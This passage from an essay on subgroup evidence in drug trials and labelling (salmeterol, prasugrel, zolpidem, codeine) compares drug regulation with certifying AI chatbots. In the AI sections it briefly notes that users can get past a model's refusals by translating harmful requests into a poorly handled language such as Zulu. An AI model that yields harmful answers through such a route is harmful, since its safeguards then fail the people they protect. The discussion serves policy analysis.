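Researchers sometimes conclude that a treatment works in men but not in women because the men's result is statistically significant and the women's is not. The results can differ in this way even when the effect is identical in both sexes, if the trial had fewer women. An interaction test avoids the mistake by comparing the two effects directly. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies a guideline for reporting trials, calls such tests helpful but warns that they typically have low power, so they often miss real differences.

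Wallach, Sullivan and Trepanowski (2017), in *Evaluation of Evidence of Statistical Support and Corroboration of Subgroup Claims*, checked subgroup claims in the abstracts of published trials. Only 46 of the 117 claims had support from an interaction test on the trial's own data. Most of those 46 had other weaknesses, such as researchers not planning the comparison in advance or not adjusting for the number of comparisons they made. Later studies tried to confirm five of the 46, and none found a statistically significant difference.

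Zero confirmations in five attempts is weaker evidence than it sounds. If 40% of the supported claims were true, and a second study always detected a true one, all five attempts would still fail about 8% of the time. Nobody tried to confirm the other 41 supported claims. There is firmer evidence that most of the claims lacked support even in the trials that produced them.

*Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* (Sherry, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) examined 379 cancer trials, which tested 4,148 subgroup effects in total. At the usual 5% threshold, that many tests would produce about 200 false positives if no real differences existed, yet only one trial corrected for the number of tests. The trials' investigators claimed 101 subgroup differences, of which Sherry and colleagues rated none highly credible and seven moderately credible. Trials that missed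 their main goal tested about two more subgroup effects on average than trials that met it, perhaps because their investigators were looking for some group in which the treatment had worked.

US policy has pursued differences by sex longer than differences by any other trait. In *Sex based subgroup differences in randomized controlled trials*, Wallach, Sullivan and colleagues (2016) looked for these differences in the Cochrane database, a large collection of systematic reviews. Of the 109 combinations of a treatment and an outcome with separate results for men and women, eight (7%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce five or six. In four cases the first published trial had found a sex difference, but none of these differences remained once later trials were added. Two trials of collecting samples at home for chlamydia and gonorrhoea tests found significant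 sex differences in opposite directions.

Only one of the eight differences appeared in UpToDate, a reference work for doctors, as advice to treat men and women differently. It concerned surgery for a moderately narrowed neck artery. A newer study, *Evaluation of reported claims of sex-based differences in treatment effects across meta-analyses*, examined 115 claims and found statistical support for 27. Another 39 had none, mostly because they relied on a significant result in one sex and a non-significant one in the other. The data needed to check the remaining 49 were unavailable.

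These surveys are good evidence against believing a subgroup claim just because it was published, but much weaker evidence that groups respond alike. Wallach and colleagues concede that many of their comparisons had too few patients to detect modest differences, and half of the comparisons rested on a single trial that included both sexes. Only 41 of the 1,141 reviews they inspected had any usable results by sex. *Age-treatment subgroup analyses in Cochrane intervention reviews* found that 189 of 928 reviews planned to compare age groups and that 162 of those never did, commonly for lack of data. Someone who wants to require subgroup evidence could cite the same numbers, since researchers will not find differences if they lack the data to look for them.

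### Whether a test must resemble the population

If most effects carry over from one group to another, then who takes part in a study matters less than how many people do. *Why Representativeness Should Be Avoided*, a 2013 paper by the epidemiologists Kenneth Rothman, John Gallacher and Elizabeth Hatch, goes further by separating describing a population from learning how a cause works. A sample needs to resemble the population if the aim is to find out how many people smoke, but not if the aim is to find out whether smoking causes lung cancer. Some of the most persuasive evidence that it does came from studying British doctors, who were not typical of smokers.

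In the published replies, Lorenzo Richiardi, Costanza Pizzi and Neil Pearce broadly agreed that causal research usually does not need a representative sample. But Shah Ebrahim and George Davey Smith, in *Should We Always Deliberately Be Non-Representative?*, resisted making this a general rule.

Whether a study of one group applies to others depends on whether the effect varies between them. A study of doctors is enough if smoking damages everyone's lungs in much the same way, but it would miss damage that depended on a trait few doctors have. Even then, a representative sample would be a poor remedy, because it would include few members of a small group. A researcher who suspects that such a group is different should recruit far more of its members than their share of the population.

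"Representative" is also a vague standard. *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms* criticises a dictionary definition that only requires a sample to resemble the population in personal characteristics, because it does not specify which ones. The Dengvaxia trials could have matched the vaccinated children in the Philippines on age and sex without revealing who had already had dengue.

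### Salmeterol

A large trial of the asthma drug salmeterol found a harm that seemed to fall mainly on Black patients, and it is still unclear whether the racial difference was real. Salmeterol is a long-acting beta-agonist, which relaxes the muscles around the airways for hours. It does not treat the inflammation that underlies asthma, which is the role of inhaled steroids.

In the 1990s, a British trial counted slightly more asthma deaths with salmeterol than with a shorter-acting drug, a difference that could have been chance. SMART, a larger American trial that began in 1996, was meant to settle the question. *The Salmeterol Multicenter Asthma Research Trial* (Nelson, Weiss and colleagues, 2006) reports that 26,355 patients added either salmeterol or a placebo to their usual treatment for 28 weeks. They saw a study doctor once, then answered questions by telephone every four weeks.

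The manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, stopped the trial in 2003 with fewer than half of the 60,000 patients it needed. The results had not met the stopping criteria set in advance, but the findings in Black patients worried the company, which was also struggling to enrol people. In the table, a life-threatening event means the patient needed a breathing tube and a ventilator.

| Outcome and patients | Salmeterol | Placebo | Relative risk (95% interval) |
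|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory death or life-threatening event, all | 50 | 36 | 1.40 (0.91–2.14) |
| The same, white patients | 29 | 28 | 1.05 (0.62–1.76) |
| The same, Black patients | 20 | 5 | 4.10 (1.54–10.90) |
| Asthma death, all | 13 | 3 | 4.37 (1.25–15.34) |
| Asthma death, white patients | 6 | 1 | 5.82 (0.70–48.37) |
| Asthma death, Black patients | 7 | 1 | 7.26 (0.89–58.94) |

The pooled result for the first outcome, the trial's main one, was inconclusive. But the risk appeared to quadruple for Black patients and hardly increase for white patients. The difference is statistically significant in a simple interaction test. The relative risk for Black patients was 3.9 times that for white patients, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.3 to 11.8.

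There are still reasons for doubt. The figure for Black patients rests on 25 events, and the investigators decided to examine race, steroid use and method of recruitment only after the interim results. Most of the excess harm in the trial as a whole occurred in 1998, and nobody could explain why. Black patients on placebo had slightly fewer severe events than white patients on placebo (0.22% against 0.30%), although their asthma was worse at the start. An unusually low count in this group may have exaggerated the ratio.

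For asthma deaths, the pooled result did show a clear harm, and the relative risks for Black and white patients were similar, as Peto would expect, though both were extremely uncertain. But a similar proportional effect causes more harm in a group already at higher risk. The trial recorded about 2.5 extra asthma deaths per 1,000 Black patients on salmeterol, compared with about 0.5 per 1,000 white patients.

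One possible explanation is that salmeterol relieved symptoms while the inflammation went untreated. At the start of the trial, 38% of Black patients and 49% of white patients were using inhaled steroids. *Prescribing of long-acting beta-2-agonists/inhaled corticosteroids after the SMART trial* reports that the increase in severe events was statistically significant among Black patients not using steroids (relative risk 5.6, interval 1.2 to 25.3) but not among those using them. An interaction test is meant to replace this kind of comparison, in which one group's result is significant and the other's is not. The relative risk with steroids was still 3.0 (0.8 to 11.1), and the two estimates are too uncertain to show that the risks differed. Nelson and colleagues themselves conclude that the trial could not show whether steroids made the difference.

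GlaxoSmithKline wrote to doctors in 2003, and salmeterol's label later carried a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind. The warning extended well beyond the patients in whom the signal was strongest. Lang notes in the *Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine* that it also appeared on two drugs SMART had not tested: formoterol, which is related to salmeterol, and Advair, which combines salmeterol with a steroid.

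In 2011 the FDA ordered manufacturers to compare combinations of a long-acting beta-agonist and a steroid with a steroid alone. FDA (2017) describes four completed trials with 41,297 patients. In the three that enrolled adults and adolescents, 116 patients on a combination had a serious asthma event, compared with 105 on a steroid alone (hazard ratio 1.10, interval 0.85 to 1.44). Almost all of these events were hospital admissions. The agency removed the boxed warning from the combinations in December 2017 and kept it on long-acting beta-agonists sold without a steroid.

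The FDA found that the results for Black patients were consistent with the overall result. Among the 3,419 Black patients in the adult and adolescent trials, one of which ended early, the relative risk was 1.08. The interval ran from 0.58 to 2.01, so a fourfold increase is very unlikely but a doubling is barely possible.

These trials tested a different treatment from SMART's, so they cannot show whether the original signal was real. Most of the Black patients in SMART were not using a steroid when they started salmeterol, whereas everyone in the later trials had one. The later trials also recorded too few deaths and ventilator cases to compare. The racial difference in SMART may have been chance, or it may have been real and due to missing steroids, more severe asthma, worse access to care or some biological difference. If missing steroids were the reason, race was a proxy for steroid use,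 much as age was a proxy for past dengue infection in the Dengvaxia case. The current warning would then protect patients better than one addressed to Black patients.

Later research gives some reason to expect differences in how Black patients respond to asthma drugs. National Jewish Health's *African American Children Respond Differently to Asthma Medications* reports that treatment guidelines do not necessarily apply to Black children. The researchers found no biological markers that predicted a child's response, and the child's share of African ancestry did not predict it either.

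### The same argument for AI models

In medicine, the argument for the pooled result starts from shared biology. Similarly, every request to an AI system goes through the same model. If safety training has given that model a single mechanism for refusing harmful requests of every kind and in every language, a test on a million prompts measures that mechanism very precisely, and a certifier can infer a lot about a group that the test left out. Some evidence suggests that refusal does work through a single mechanism in language models.

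On this view, one unsafe answer in 100 Zulu prompts is no reason to withhold approval from a model with a pooled failure rate of 0.2%. The Zulu figure is probably noise, like the result for Libras. Investigating every such result could delay release, and retraining the model to remove it might make the model worse for everyone else without making it safer in Zulu.

The argument holds only if requests from every group set off the mechanism about equally reliably. To refuse a harmful request, a model must first recognise it as harmful. Suppose that it refuses 99.9% of the requests it recognises, whatever the language, and that it recognises 99.9% of harmful requests in English but only 90% in Zulu. The failure rates are then

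English: 1 − 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.2%

Zulu: 1 − 0.90 × 0.999 ≈ 10%

The refusal mechanism is identical in both languages, and the Zulu failure rate is still 50 times as high.

The comparison with drugs is also weaker because Peto's advice concerns proportional effects. He expects aspirin to cut deaths by a similar fraction in most groups, but he doesn't expect all groups to have the same death rate. An AI failure rate is more like a death rate than a drug's effect. Safety training might cut unsafe answers by 95% for everyone and leave one group at 0.1% and another, which started out ten times worse, at 1%. The second group would still be over a 0.5% limit, even though the training worked equally well for both. Rothman thinks a representative sample does matter when the goal is to describe a population, which is what a failure rate does.

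A certifier also has less room for error than a doctor deciding whether to give aspirin. If aspirin's true benefit in some group is half the average, the doctor should probably still prescribe it. But if a group's failure rate is three times the average, it can exceed the limit even when the average is well below it.

Developers can partly check whether the pooled result carries over to untested groups by spreading the test across many groups. Running 500 prompts in each of 20 very different languages gives a rough idea of how much the failure rate varies between languages, which 10,000 prompts in English can't do. If all 20 rates are close together, the model will probably behave similarly in a 21st language. This inference is less reliable for a low-resource language, which the model has probably learned less well than the others.

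Testing for refusals will not help when the danger lies in the user's circumstances, as in the fasting example, because the question may contain nothing for the model to refuse.

Deliberate misuse raises a further difficulty because users, unlike patients in a drug trial, can choose their subgroup. Someone looking for help with a crime can translate the request into whichever language the model handles worst. Anyone with translation software can then exploit a weakness in a language that accounts for 1% of ordinary use, so the language's small share of the test set understates how much harm the weakness could do.

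## The case for approving a narrower use and labelling the limits

A certifier can approve an AI system only for the groups and uses in which tests showed it to be safe, and require a label that lists where tests found harm and where safety is unknown. Requiring evidence from every group and trusting the pooled result both lead to a single yes or no for the whole product. With a narrower approval, people who could benefit don't have to wait for studies of other groups, and everyone else gets a warning.

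Regulators took a similar approach with the dengue vaccine Dengvaxia, approving it only for people aged 9 and over. The age limit failed to protect some children because the vaccine was dangerous for those who had never had dengue. A narrower approval therefore protects people only if its limits are based on the trait that determines the risk, and if doctors or users follow them.

### What a US drug label contains

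Federal rules fix what the label of a prescription drug must cover. Four parts deal with subgroups.

| Part of the label | What it covers | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Indication | The disease and patients the approval covers, including any limit to a particular group | The company may not promote the drug for other uses |
| Contraindication | Patients for whom the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit | The company must list them; a doctor may still prescribe |
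| Boxed warning | Dangers that can kill or seriously injure, set in a box at the top | The company may not run advertisements that name the drug and leave out its risks |
| Use in specific populations | Pregnancy, breastfeeding, children, older people and often kidney or liver disease | The company must admit when evidence is missing |

Drug-labelling rules separate missing evidence from evidence of harm. A contraindication must rest on a known hazard, not a theoretical one. If the trials enrolled too few people aged 65 or over to tell whether they respond differently, the company must state this under "use in specific populations". It must also state if nobody has shown the drug to be safe in children. On an AI label, "not tested in Zulu" and "gives dangerous answers in Zulu" would likewise belong in different sections.

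Almost all of these duties fall on the company. The FDA does not regulate how doctors practise, so a doctor may prescribe an approved drug to someone its label does not cover, which is called off-label use. David Radley, Stan Finkelstein and Randall Stafford estimated in 2006 that about a fifth of the prescriptions American office-based doctors wrote for common drugs were off-label. A doctor can prescribe a drug despite a contraindication, but may have to defend the decision in a malpractice suit, and an insurer may refuse to pay for the drug.

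For a few very dangerous drugs, the FDA requires more than a label. The acne drug isotretinoin causes severe birth defects, so a pharmacist may dispense it only after a central computer system authorises the prescription. If the patient could become pregnant, the system requires a negative pregnancy test.

### Prasugrel

Prasugrel (sold as Effient) stops blood platelets from clumping into clots. *Prasugrel versus clopidogrel in patients with acute coronary syndromes* (2007) reports a trial comparing it with clopidogrel, an older drug of the same kind. The 13,608 patients had a heart attack or unstable angina (chest pain that often precedes one) and were due to have a blocked artery opened with a catheter. Over the following months, 9.9% of patients on prasugrel had a heart attack or stroke, or died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 12.1% on clopidogrel. But 2.4% of patients on prasugrel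 had major bleeding, compared with 1.8% on clopidogrel, and fatal bleeding was also more common on prasugrel.

Prasugrel still had better results when the investigators counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and major bleeds together. Because the drug increased bleeding as well as providing a benefit, they then looked for patients who had not benefited overall. They found three such groups, and the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for prasugrel, as revised in 2013, has different guidance for each.

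| Patients | Hazard ratio for death, heart attack, stroke or major bleeding (95% interval) | Position on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack | 1.54 (1.02–2.32) | Contraindicated |
| Aged 75 or over | 0.99 (0.81–1.21) | Generally not recommended, except for patients with diabetes or an earlier heart attack |
| Under 60 kg | 1.03 (0.69–1.53) | Consider 5 mg a day instead of 10 mg |

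Only 518 patients, fewer than 4% of the total, had a history of stroke or transient ischaemic attack. In this group, 6.5% of those on prasugrel (roughly 17 patients) had a stroke during the trial, compared with 1.2% of those on clopidogrel (roughly 3). Among all other patients, the rate was about 1% on both drugs.

Peto would have had reasons to distrust this finding. The investigators looked for it after seeing the main results, it rests on about 20 strokes, and the confidence interval for net harm only just excludes 1. The pattern also didn't fit the biology neatly. Doctors would expect a stronger anti-clotting drug to cause more bleeding in a damaged brain, and it did, but strokes caused by clots also rose, from 1.2% to 4.2%. But an interaction test on the net outcome was statistically significant, and a mistaken exclusion would have done these patients little harm, since they could take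 clopidogrel.

After an 18-month review, the FDA approved prasugrel in July 2009 with its sternest warning, according to *FDA clears Eli Lilly's blood thinner Effient* (Perrone, 2009). The Hospitalist reports that the boxed warning at approval already advised against using the drug after a stroke or transient ischaemic attack.

Approval based on the pooled result would have let these stroke patients take prasugrel. If the certifier had insisted on adequate evidence from every group, Lilly would have had to test more stroke patients with a drug that appeared to cause strokes. The narrower approval avoided both outcomes and let the other 96% of patients have a drug that worked better for them.

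The label's advice for the lighter patients has less evidence behind it. They have more active drug in their blood and bleed more on 10 mg, so a lower dose is a sensible guess. But according to the label, nobody had prospectively studied whether 5 mg was safe or effective. A label can list a tested limit next to an educated guess, and a busy doctor may not notice the difference.

Some doctors prescribed prasugrel to the excluded patients anyway. MDedge describes a review of Michigan records in which 5% to 10% of patients given the drug after an artery procedure had a contraindication, as the researchers defined it. Their definition included age and low weight, which the label does not treat as contraindications, but just over half of these patients had had an earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack. Patients with that history therefore made up roughly 3% to 5% of all those on prasugrel,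 about the same share as in the trial, which took place before anyone knew of the danger. The comparison is rough, because the trial had turned away people with a recent stroke and ordinary patients are often sicker than trial volunteers. Doctors may have avoided prasugrel in many stroke patients but still given it to some.

### Zolpidem

The FDA approved the sleeping pill zolpidem (Ambien) in 1992. For two decades the label recommended the same 10 mg starting dose for men and women. In January 2013 the agency told manufacturers to halve that dose for women, according to its *Risk of next-morning impairment after use of insomnia drugs* (2013). About 9 million Americans had received the drug from retail pharmacies in 2011, and 63% of them were women.

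The FDA was worried about patients driving the morning after taking zolpidem. It judged that blood levels above about 50 nanograms per millilitre could impair driving enough to raise the risk of a crash. In trials with about 250 men and 250 women, 15% of the women and 3% of the men were still above 50 nanograms per millilitre eight hours after a 10 mg dose.

FDA officials changed the dose of zolpidem instead of adding another warning because people impaired by the drug often don't realise it (Gaffney, 2013, *Top CDER Regulators Explain Logic Behind Sleep-Aid Restrictions, New Requirements*). A patient who took a warning seriously might still feel fine and drive.

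The new label halved the recommended dose for women, but it also recommended that doctors consider 5 mg for men. Doctors could raise the dose to 10 mg for either sex if the lower dose did not work.

Sex was also a coarse guide to who was at risk. On the full dose of the extended-release tablet, 33% of women and 25% of men were above the threshold in the morning. A man on that dose was more likely to be above the threshold than a woman on the ordinary tablet, but the label still allowed men to start on the full dose.

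The strongest evidence for a biological difference comes from how fast people clear the drug. *Zolpidem and Gender* (2019) gives an average clearance of 236 millilitres of blood per minute in women and 364 in men, which is 35% lower. Since total exposure to a drug is the dose divided by the clearance,

woman on 10 mg compared with man on 10 mg: 364 / 236 ≈ 1.54

woman on 5 mg compared with man on 10 mg: 0.5 × 1.54 ≈ 0.77

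Halving the dose takes the average woman from about 54% more exposure than a man to 23% less. A dose of about 6.5 mg would have made their average exposure equal. But the FDA was trying to keep high morning levels rare, and matching the averages would not necessarily do that.

High drug levels matter only if they impair people, and the evidence that they do is much weaker. *Zolpidem and Gender* finds that in laboratory studies nobody could distinguish people on zolpidem from people on a placebo eight hours after the dose. Road tests at eight hours found no impairment in either sex after 10 mg of the ordinary tablet, and no clinical trial found more adverse reactions in women. The paper concludes that the evidence does not support a lower dose for women, and that some women may now get too little of the drug to sleep.

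These findings do not fully address the FDA's concern about the minority with high levels. In a road test with 20 women, only about three would be above the threshold, and any bad driving by them could be lost in the group's average. But supporters of the lower dose had not shown that those women drove badly at eight hours. According to Gaffney, the officials drew on a study that tested drivers three hours after they took a different zolpidem product.

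### How the sex difference became accepted

That product was Intermezzo, a low-dose tablet for people who wake in the middle of the night. *Making a ‘sex-difference fact’*, by the historians and philosophers of science Zhao, DiMarco and colleagues (2023), traces the decision on women's doses to the difficulties Intermezzo's maker, Transcept, had in getting it approved.

The FDA rejected Intermezzo after its first submission in 2008 because patients would have less time between taking the drug and driving. Transcept then ran a driving study with 20 men and 20 women. The study found no clinically significant impairment four hours after the dose, although one woman, the lightest participant, fell asleep at the wheel. In July 2011 the agency rejected the drug again and, for the first time, raised sex as a possible reason for high levels of the drug in the blood.

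Transcept replied that body weight explained the difference. Three of five studies had found significantly slower clearance in women, but none did after adjustment for weight. The FDA was not persuaded, since its own analyses suggested that weight alone did not predict how fast a person cleared the drug.

In November 2011, with approval at risk, Transcept proposed Intermezzo doses of 1.75 mg for women and 3.5 mg for men. It reanalysed old studies rather than running a new one, and estimated women's blood levels on the lower dose partly by halving their levels on the higher dose. The lower dose also worked in men, but Transcept did not propose it for them. The FDA approved Intermezzo that month, and the review led directly to the change for Ambien in 2013.

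Zhao and colleagues call the decision a pragmatic concession, not a discovery about biology, but later accounts presented it as one. Officials at the National Institutes of Health cited it in 2014 when they announced a policy of studying both sexes in animals and cells. The television programme *60 Minutes* covered it, and scientific papers later cited the programme as evidence. Some papers claimed that reports of car crashes or emergency visits by women had prompted the change, and many left out the advice that men should consider the lower dose too.

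The historians' case has a weak point. They list *Zolpidem and Gender* among the studies in which the sex difference usually lost statistical significance once researchers adjusted for weight, but the paper's abstract states that weight did not explain the difference. The FDA's *Questions and Answers* on the decision reports no relationship between weight and blood level. A difference can also lose significance in a small study without disappearing. The average difference in clearance is probably real, but it is still in doubt whether it harms women and whether sex is the best trait to put on the label.

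Other regulators read the evidence differently. In 2014, the European Medicines Agency declined to set a separate dose for women, and Zhao and colleagues name Canada as the only country to follow the FDA. Sex-specific doses are rare on US drug labels. Zhao and colleagues describe zolpidem as the only drug with one, but *Effect of CYP3A4 metabolism on sex differences in the pharmacokinetics and pharmacodynamics* also names desmopressin, a drug for night-time urination.

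### Whether doctors followed the new dose

Doctors did change what they prescribed, but slowly and unevenly. In the health service for US veterans, the share of women on zolpidem who got more than the new dose fell from 75.9% in 2011 to 29.1% in 2016, according to *Gender Differences in Prescribing of Zolpidem in the Veterans Health Administration* (2019). The service had also issued its own directive, which may have had more effect than the label. For some of the remaining 29%, doctors may have been following the FDA's advice, which let them raise the dose for women who needed more.

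First prescriptions avoid that ambiguity. *Zolpidem prescribing practices before and after Food and Drug Administration required product* (2017) samples 400 new patients in a Colorado health system. The share of younger women who started on the low dose rose from 42% to 70%. Among younger men it rose from 38% to 50%, a change that could have been due to chance. The study of veterans cites a result from elsewhere in which only 16% of prescriptions followed the recommendation.

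Kesselheim, Donneyong and colleagues (2017) found in *Changes in prescribing and healthcare resource utilization after FDA Drug Safety Communications* that use of the lower-dose forms rose by 30% among commercially insured patients. Their data stop at the end of 2013, less than a year after the announcement.

Nobody has shown that the FDA's action on zolpidem prevented injuries. *Changes in emergency department visits for zolpidem-attributed adverse drug reactions after FDA* (Geller, Zhou and colleagues) estimated national rates of emergency visits from 644 hospital cases. Visits per prescription fell by about 7% every six months from 2010 to 2014, then rose by about 14% every six months until the end of 2017. Neither trend was statistically significant, and the fall had begun before the FDA acted. The figures cover every kind of adverse reaction, mostly in people aged 50 or over, so a drop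 in crashes among younger women could easily be hidden.

### Labels for AI systems

AI developers already publish something like a label. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, 2019) proposed that a short document accompany every released model. The document would list intended and out-of-scope uses, and give test results for separate groups and for combinations of them, such as older women. Developers widely adopted the name, but many of their cards mainly give results pooled across groups.

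Meta's card for Llama 3.1, a model it released in 2024 for anyone to download, resembles a drug label in form. It lists eight supported languages: English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. Use in any other language is out of scope, much as an unlisted disease is outside a drug's indication. But Meta trained the model on other languages too, and it could produce text in them. Developers could adapt it for an unsupported language, such as Zulu, but Meta made them responsible for doing so safely. This is like off-label prescribing, except that the developer making the decision may have no training in safety.

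"Supported" can also mean several things, whereas a drug's indication has a fixed legal meaning. A company may list a language because the model writes it fluently, or because someone has translated the menus, without having tested whether the model refuses dangerous requests in it. A certifier who relied on these lists would need to define what a developer must show before adding a language.

Age limits are the most common restriction on who may use a chatbot. In 2025 OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13 for ChatGPT and required a parent's permission for users under 18, while Anthropic restricted Claude to adults. Such a limit works like a drug contraindication that patients must apply themselves, because a child can enter a false date of birth.

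In *Using labels to limit AI misuse in health* (2024), Elaine Nsoesie and Marzyeh Ghassemi, who study AI in health, proposed "responsible use" labels modelled on the FDA's. The labels would tell hospitals and others what a model is and is not for. Ghassemi has argued that having to disclose a model's limits would change developers' behaviour well before release. For example, a developer who will have to reveal that a chatbot learned only from conversations with men has a reason to add conversations with women before releasing it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of certain high-risk systems to state known limits.

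Singapore has considered labels for the general public. In July 2024 Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, announced plans for AI developers to tell users how their applications use data, what the test results were and what risks remain. She compared this to the safety labels on medicines and household appliances. By the middle of 2025 the plan had advanced further on testing than on labels. That May the government's media and technology regulator published a draft "starter kit" for testing applications built on language models, covering risks such as false statements and leaks of private data. Common tests would make labels easier to compare, but the kit was voluntary and did not require developers to show users the results.

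### When there is no prescriber

The obvious objection to AI labels is that chatbot users have nobody like a doctor to read the label and apply it for them. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model can employ someone to read its label, but a person using a chatbot on a phone may not even read the language the label is written in. Even trained prescribers started three in ten of the younger women in Colorado on more zolpidem than the label recommended, so the general public would presumably follow a warning less often.

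The FDA doubted that patients taking zolpidem could judge their own impairment, so it changed the default dose. Chatbot users often can't judge their own risk either, and the developer can similarly build a limit into the product instead of relying on users to apply it.

Limits on use are easier to enforce with software than with a pill. A chatbot can detect that a message is in an unsupported language and decline, or send it through a translation system the developer has tested. It can ask about diabetes before giving advice on fasting. A company can apply such a rule to every conversation on the same day, whereas the veterans' service was still giving many women the higher dose three years after the change. Drug regulators have begun to use the same method. Under an FDA rule finalised in December 2024, a company can seek approval to sell a drug without a prescription if buyers must first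 pass an extra check, such as a questionnaire in an app.

Built-in limits make mistakes, though. In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a system that uses a person's behaviour to estimate whether they are under 18 and, if so, gives them a more restricted ChatGPT. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's users are children, and such a system catches 90% of them while misclassifying 5% of adults. Out of 1,000 users, it would restrict 45 children and about 48 adults, and miss five children. Adults restricted by mistake can prove their age, but they have to hand over more personal data to do so.

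Illness and debt are harder to detect, because the developer has to rely on what users reveal. Many people with diabetes don't know they have it, and others would rather not tell a chatbot. Asking everyone about their health before every answer would also drive users away. The computer system for isotretinoin avoids relying on what patients reveal by requiring a laboratory test.

Enforcement also depends on who runs the model. OpenAI can restrict ChatGPT because every conversation passes through its servers. Once someone has downloaded a model such as Llama 3.1, Meta cannot stop them from using it in Zulu. The label on a downloadable model is therefore only advice, and a certifier would have to assume that people will ignore it.

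A public label can do harm that a drug label cannot. Disclosing that a model's safeguards are unreliable in Zulu warns Zulu speakers, but it also tells anyone planning a crime which language to use. A label alone leaves that route open, while blocking Zulu would close it for as long as the block works.

A block hurts the people it is meant to protect. Zulu speakers would lose the chatbot, including its many safe and useful answers. Some would turn to a worse model with no limits, or translate their questions with a tool nobody has tested for that purpose. The FDA's 1977 guideline similarly protected women from experimental drugs, but left doctors knowing less about how to treat them.

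A narrower approval can also remove a developer's reason to do more testing. A developer that is allowed to sell its chatbot in eight languages, with a label saying the others are excluded, has little to gain from testing a ninth that few paying customers speak. Drug companies likewise had little reason to run paediatric trials until Congress rewarded them for doing so and then made some trials compulsory. A certifier could guard against this by putting a time limit on the exclusion. It might approve a model for a year with Zulu excluded, and renew the approval only if the developer has run the Zulu tests.

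## The case for approving first and monitoring afterwards

Certifiers can exclude a language such as Zulu until the developer has tested it, but only if someone has thought of it. Other groups at risk may be too small or too hard to recognise for anyone to name them before release. Supporters of monitoring therefore want certifiers to approve a system on reasonable overall evidence and then look for harm in actual use. In return, the developer would have to keep searching for harm and fix, restrict or withdraw the system if it finds any.

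Drug trials can be too small to reveal rare harms to a subgroup. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2001) notes that the FDA reviews data from several thousand patients, while hundreds of thousands may take the drug after approval. If 3,000 patients take a drug in trials, about 30 will have a trait that 1% of people share. If the drug kills one in 1,000 people with that trait, the trials have only a 3% chance of recording such a death, and the company would need about 300,000 patients to raise that chance to 95%. If 500,000 people then take the approved drug, it will kill about five of them, and those deaths may be the first evidence of the danger.

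Regulators often learn of serious dangers only after approving a drug. Of 548 new drugs approved from 1975 to 1999, 45 later acquired boxed warnings and 16 left the market, according to a research summary in NEJM Clinician. Half of the withdrawals came within two years of the drug's introduction.

### Drugs withdrawn between 1997 and 2000

The GAO found that eight of ten withdrawn drugs had posed greater risks to women, but the eight included different kinds of cases, which the FDA asked the auditors to separate more clearly. Four of the drugs may have injured more women simply because more women took them. The other four injured more women even though doctors prescribed them widely to both sexes.

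| Drug and its use | Time on the market | Main danger | Who took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pondimin, appetite suppressant | 24 years | Damaged heart valves | Mostly women |
| Redux, appetite suppressant | 17 months | Damaged heart valves | Mostly women |
| Rezulin, diabetes | 3 years | Liver failure | More women than men |
| Lotronex, irritable bowel syndrome | 10 months | Bowel inflammation from poor blood flow | Approved for women only |
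| Posicor, high blood pressure and angina | 1 year | Slowed heartbeat, dangerous interactions with 26 drugs | Both sexes |
| Seldane, allergies | 13 years | Irregular heartbeat | Both sexes |
| Hismanal, allergies | 10 years | Irregular heartbeat | Both sexes |
| Propulsid, digestive problems | 7 years | Irregular heartbeat | Both sexes |

A biological difference probably explains the last three. These drugs can lengthen the interval between the heart's contractions, which sometimes causes a fatal irregular rhythm. The interval is naturally longer in women, and male sex hormones make the heart less sensitive to the drugs. Posicor slowed or stopped the heartbeat, especially in elderly women, but the GAO gives no specific mechanism.

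Monitoring exposed these differences, which supports approving first, but Seldane stayed on sale for 13 years. Part of that delay came from failing to control a danger doctors already knew about. Seldane's label warned against the drug combinations that caused the harm, but patients took them anyway. Regulators also weigh a drug against its alternatives before removing it. Rezulin stayed on the market despite deaths from liver failure until the FDA had approved safer drugs with similar benefits.

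### Codeine

The liver turns codeine, an opioid painkiller, into morphine. Some people inherit genes that make this happen unusually fast and completely, so an ordinary dose can give them enough morphine to stop their breathing. Only a genetic test can identify these ultra-rapid metabolizers. In 2012 the FDA estimated that they generally make up 1 to 7 in 100 people, and as many as 28 in 100 in certain ethnic groups.

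That August, the FDA began reviewing reports of children who died or became seriously ill after taking codeine following surgery to remove their tonsils or adenoids. The FDA's *Safety review update of codeine use in children* (2013) describes a search of agency records back to 1969 that found ten deaths and three overdoses. The children were between 21 months and nine years old, and most appeared to have received appropriate doses.

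In February 2013 the FDA added a boxed warning and a contraindication against giving children codeine after this surgery. The contraindication covered every child who had the operation, because doctors could not easily tell which of them were ultra-rapid metabolizers. The agency did not recommend routine genetic testing, because some children with normal metabolism can produce similar amounts of morphine.

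Doctors could still prescribe codeine to children for other pain and for coughs, and nearly 1.9 million patients aged 18 and under received it in 2014. FDA (2017) reports that a second search, covering 1969 to May 2015, found 64 children with serious breathing problems, of whom 24 had died, 21 of them under 12. The two searches used different criteria, so the higher death count does not mean that 14 more children died between the searches. In April 2017 the agency extended the contraindication to any use of codeine for pain or coughs in children under 12. It also advised women not to breastfeed while taking codeine, after the death of a baby whose mother was an ultra-rapid metabolizer.

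No trial of ordinary size would have revealed the danger. About 1.7 million American children received codeine in 2011, and if 3% were ultra-rapid metabolizers, that group numbered about 50,000. Reported deaths averaged about one every two years. Even if the true number was ten times higher and every death was in this group, the risk to each child in it was about one in 10,000. A trial with 3,000 children would have included about 90 ultra-rapid metabolizers and had about a 1% chance of recording such a death.

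Critics can point out that the first boxed warning came 44 years after the earliest reports the FDA searched. The reports also rarely identified the group, since only ten of the 64 gave the child's genetic status. Seven of those ten children were ultra-rapid metabolizers, and five of the seven died. As in the Dengvaxia trials, most of the records omitted the trait that mattered, so the FDA based its restrictions on age and surgery, which a doctor can see.

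### How adverse-event reporting works

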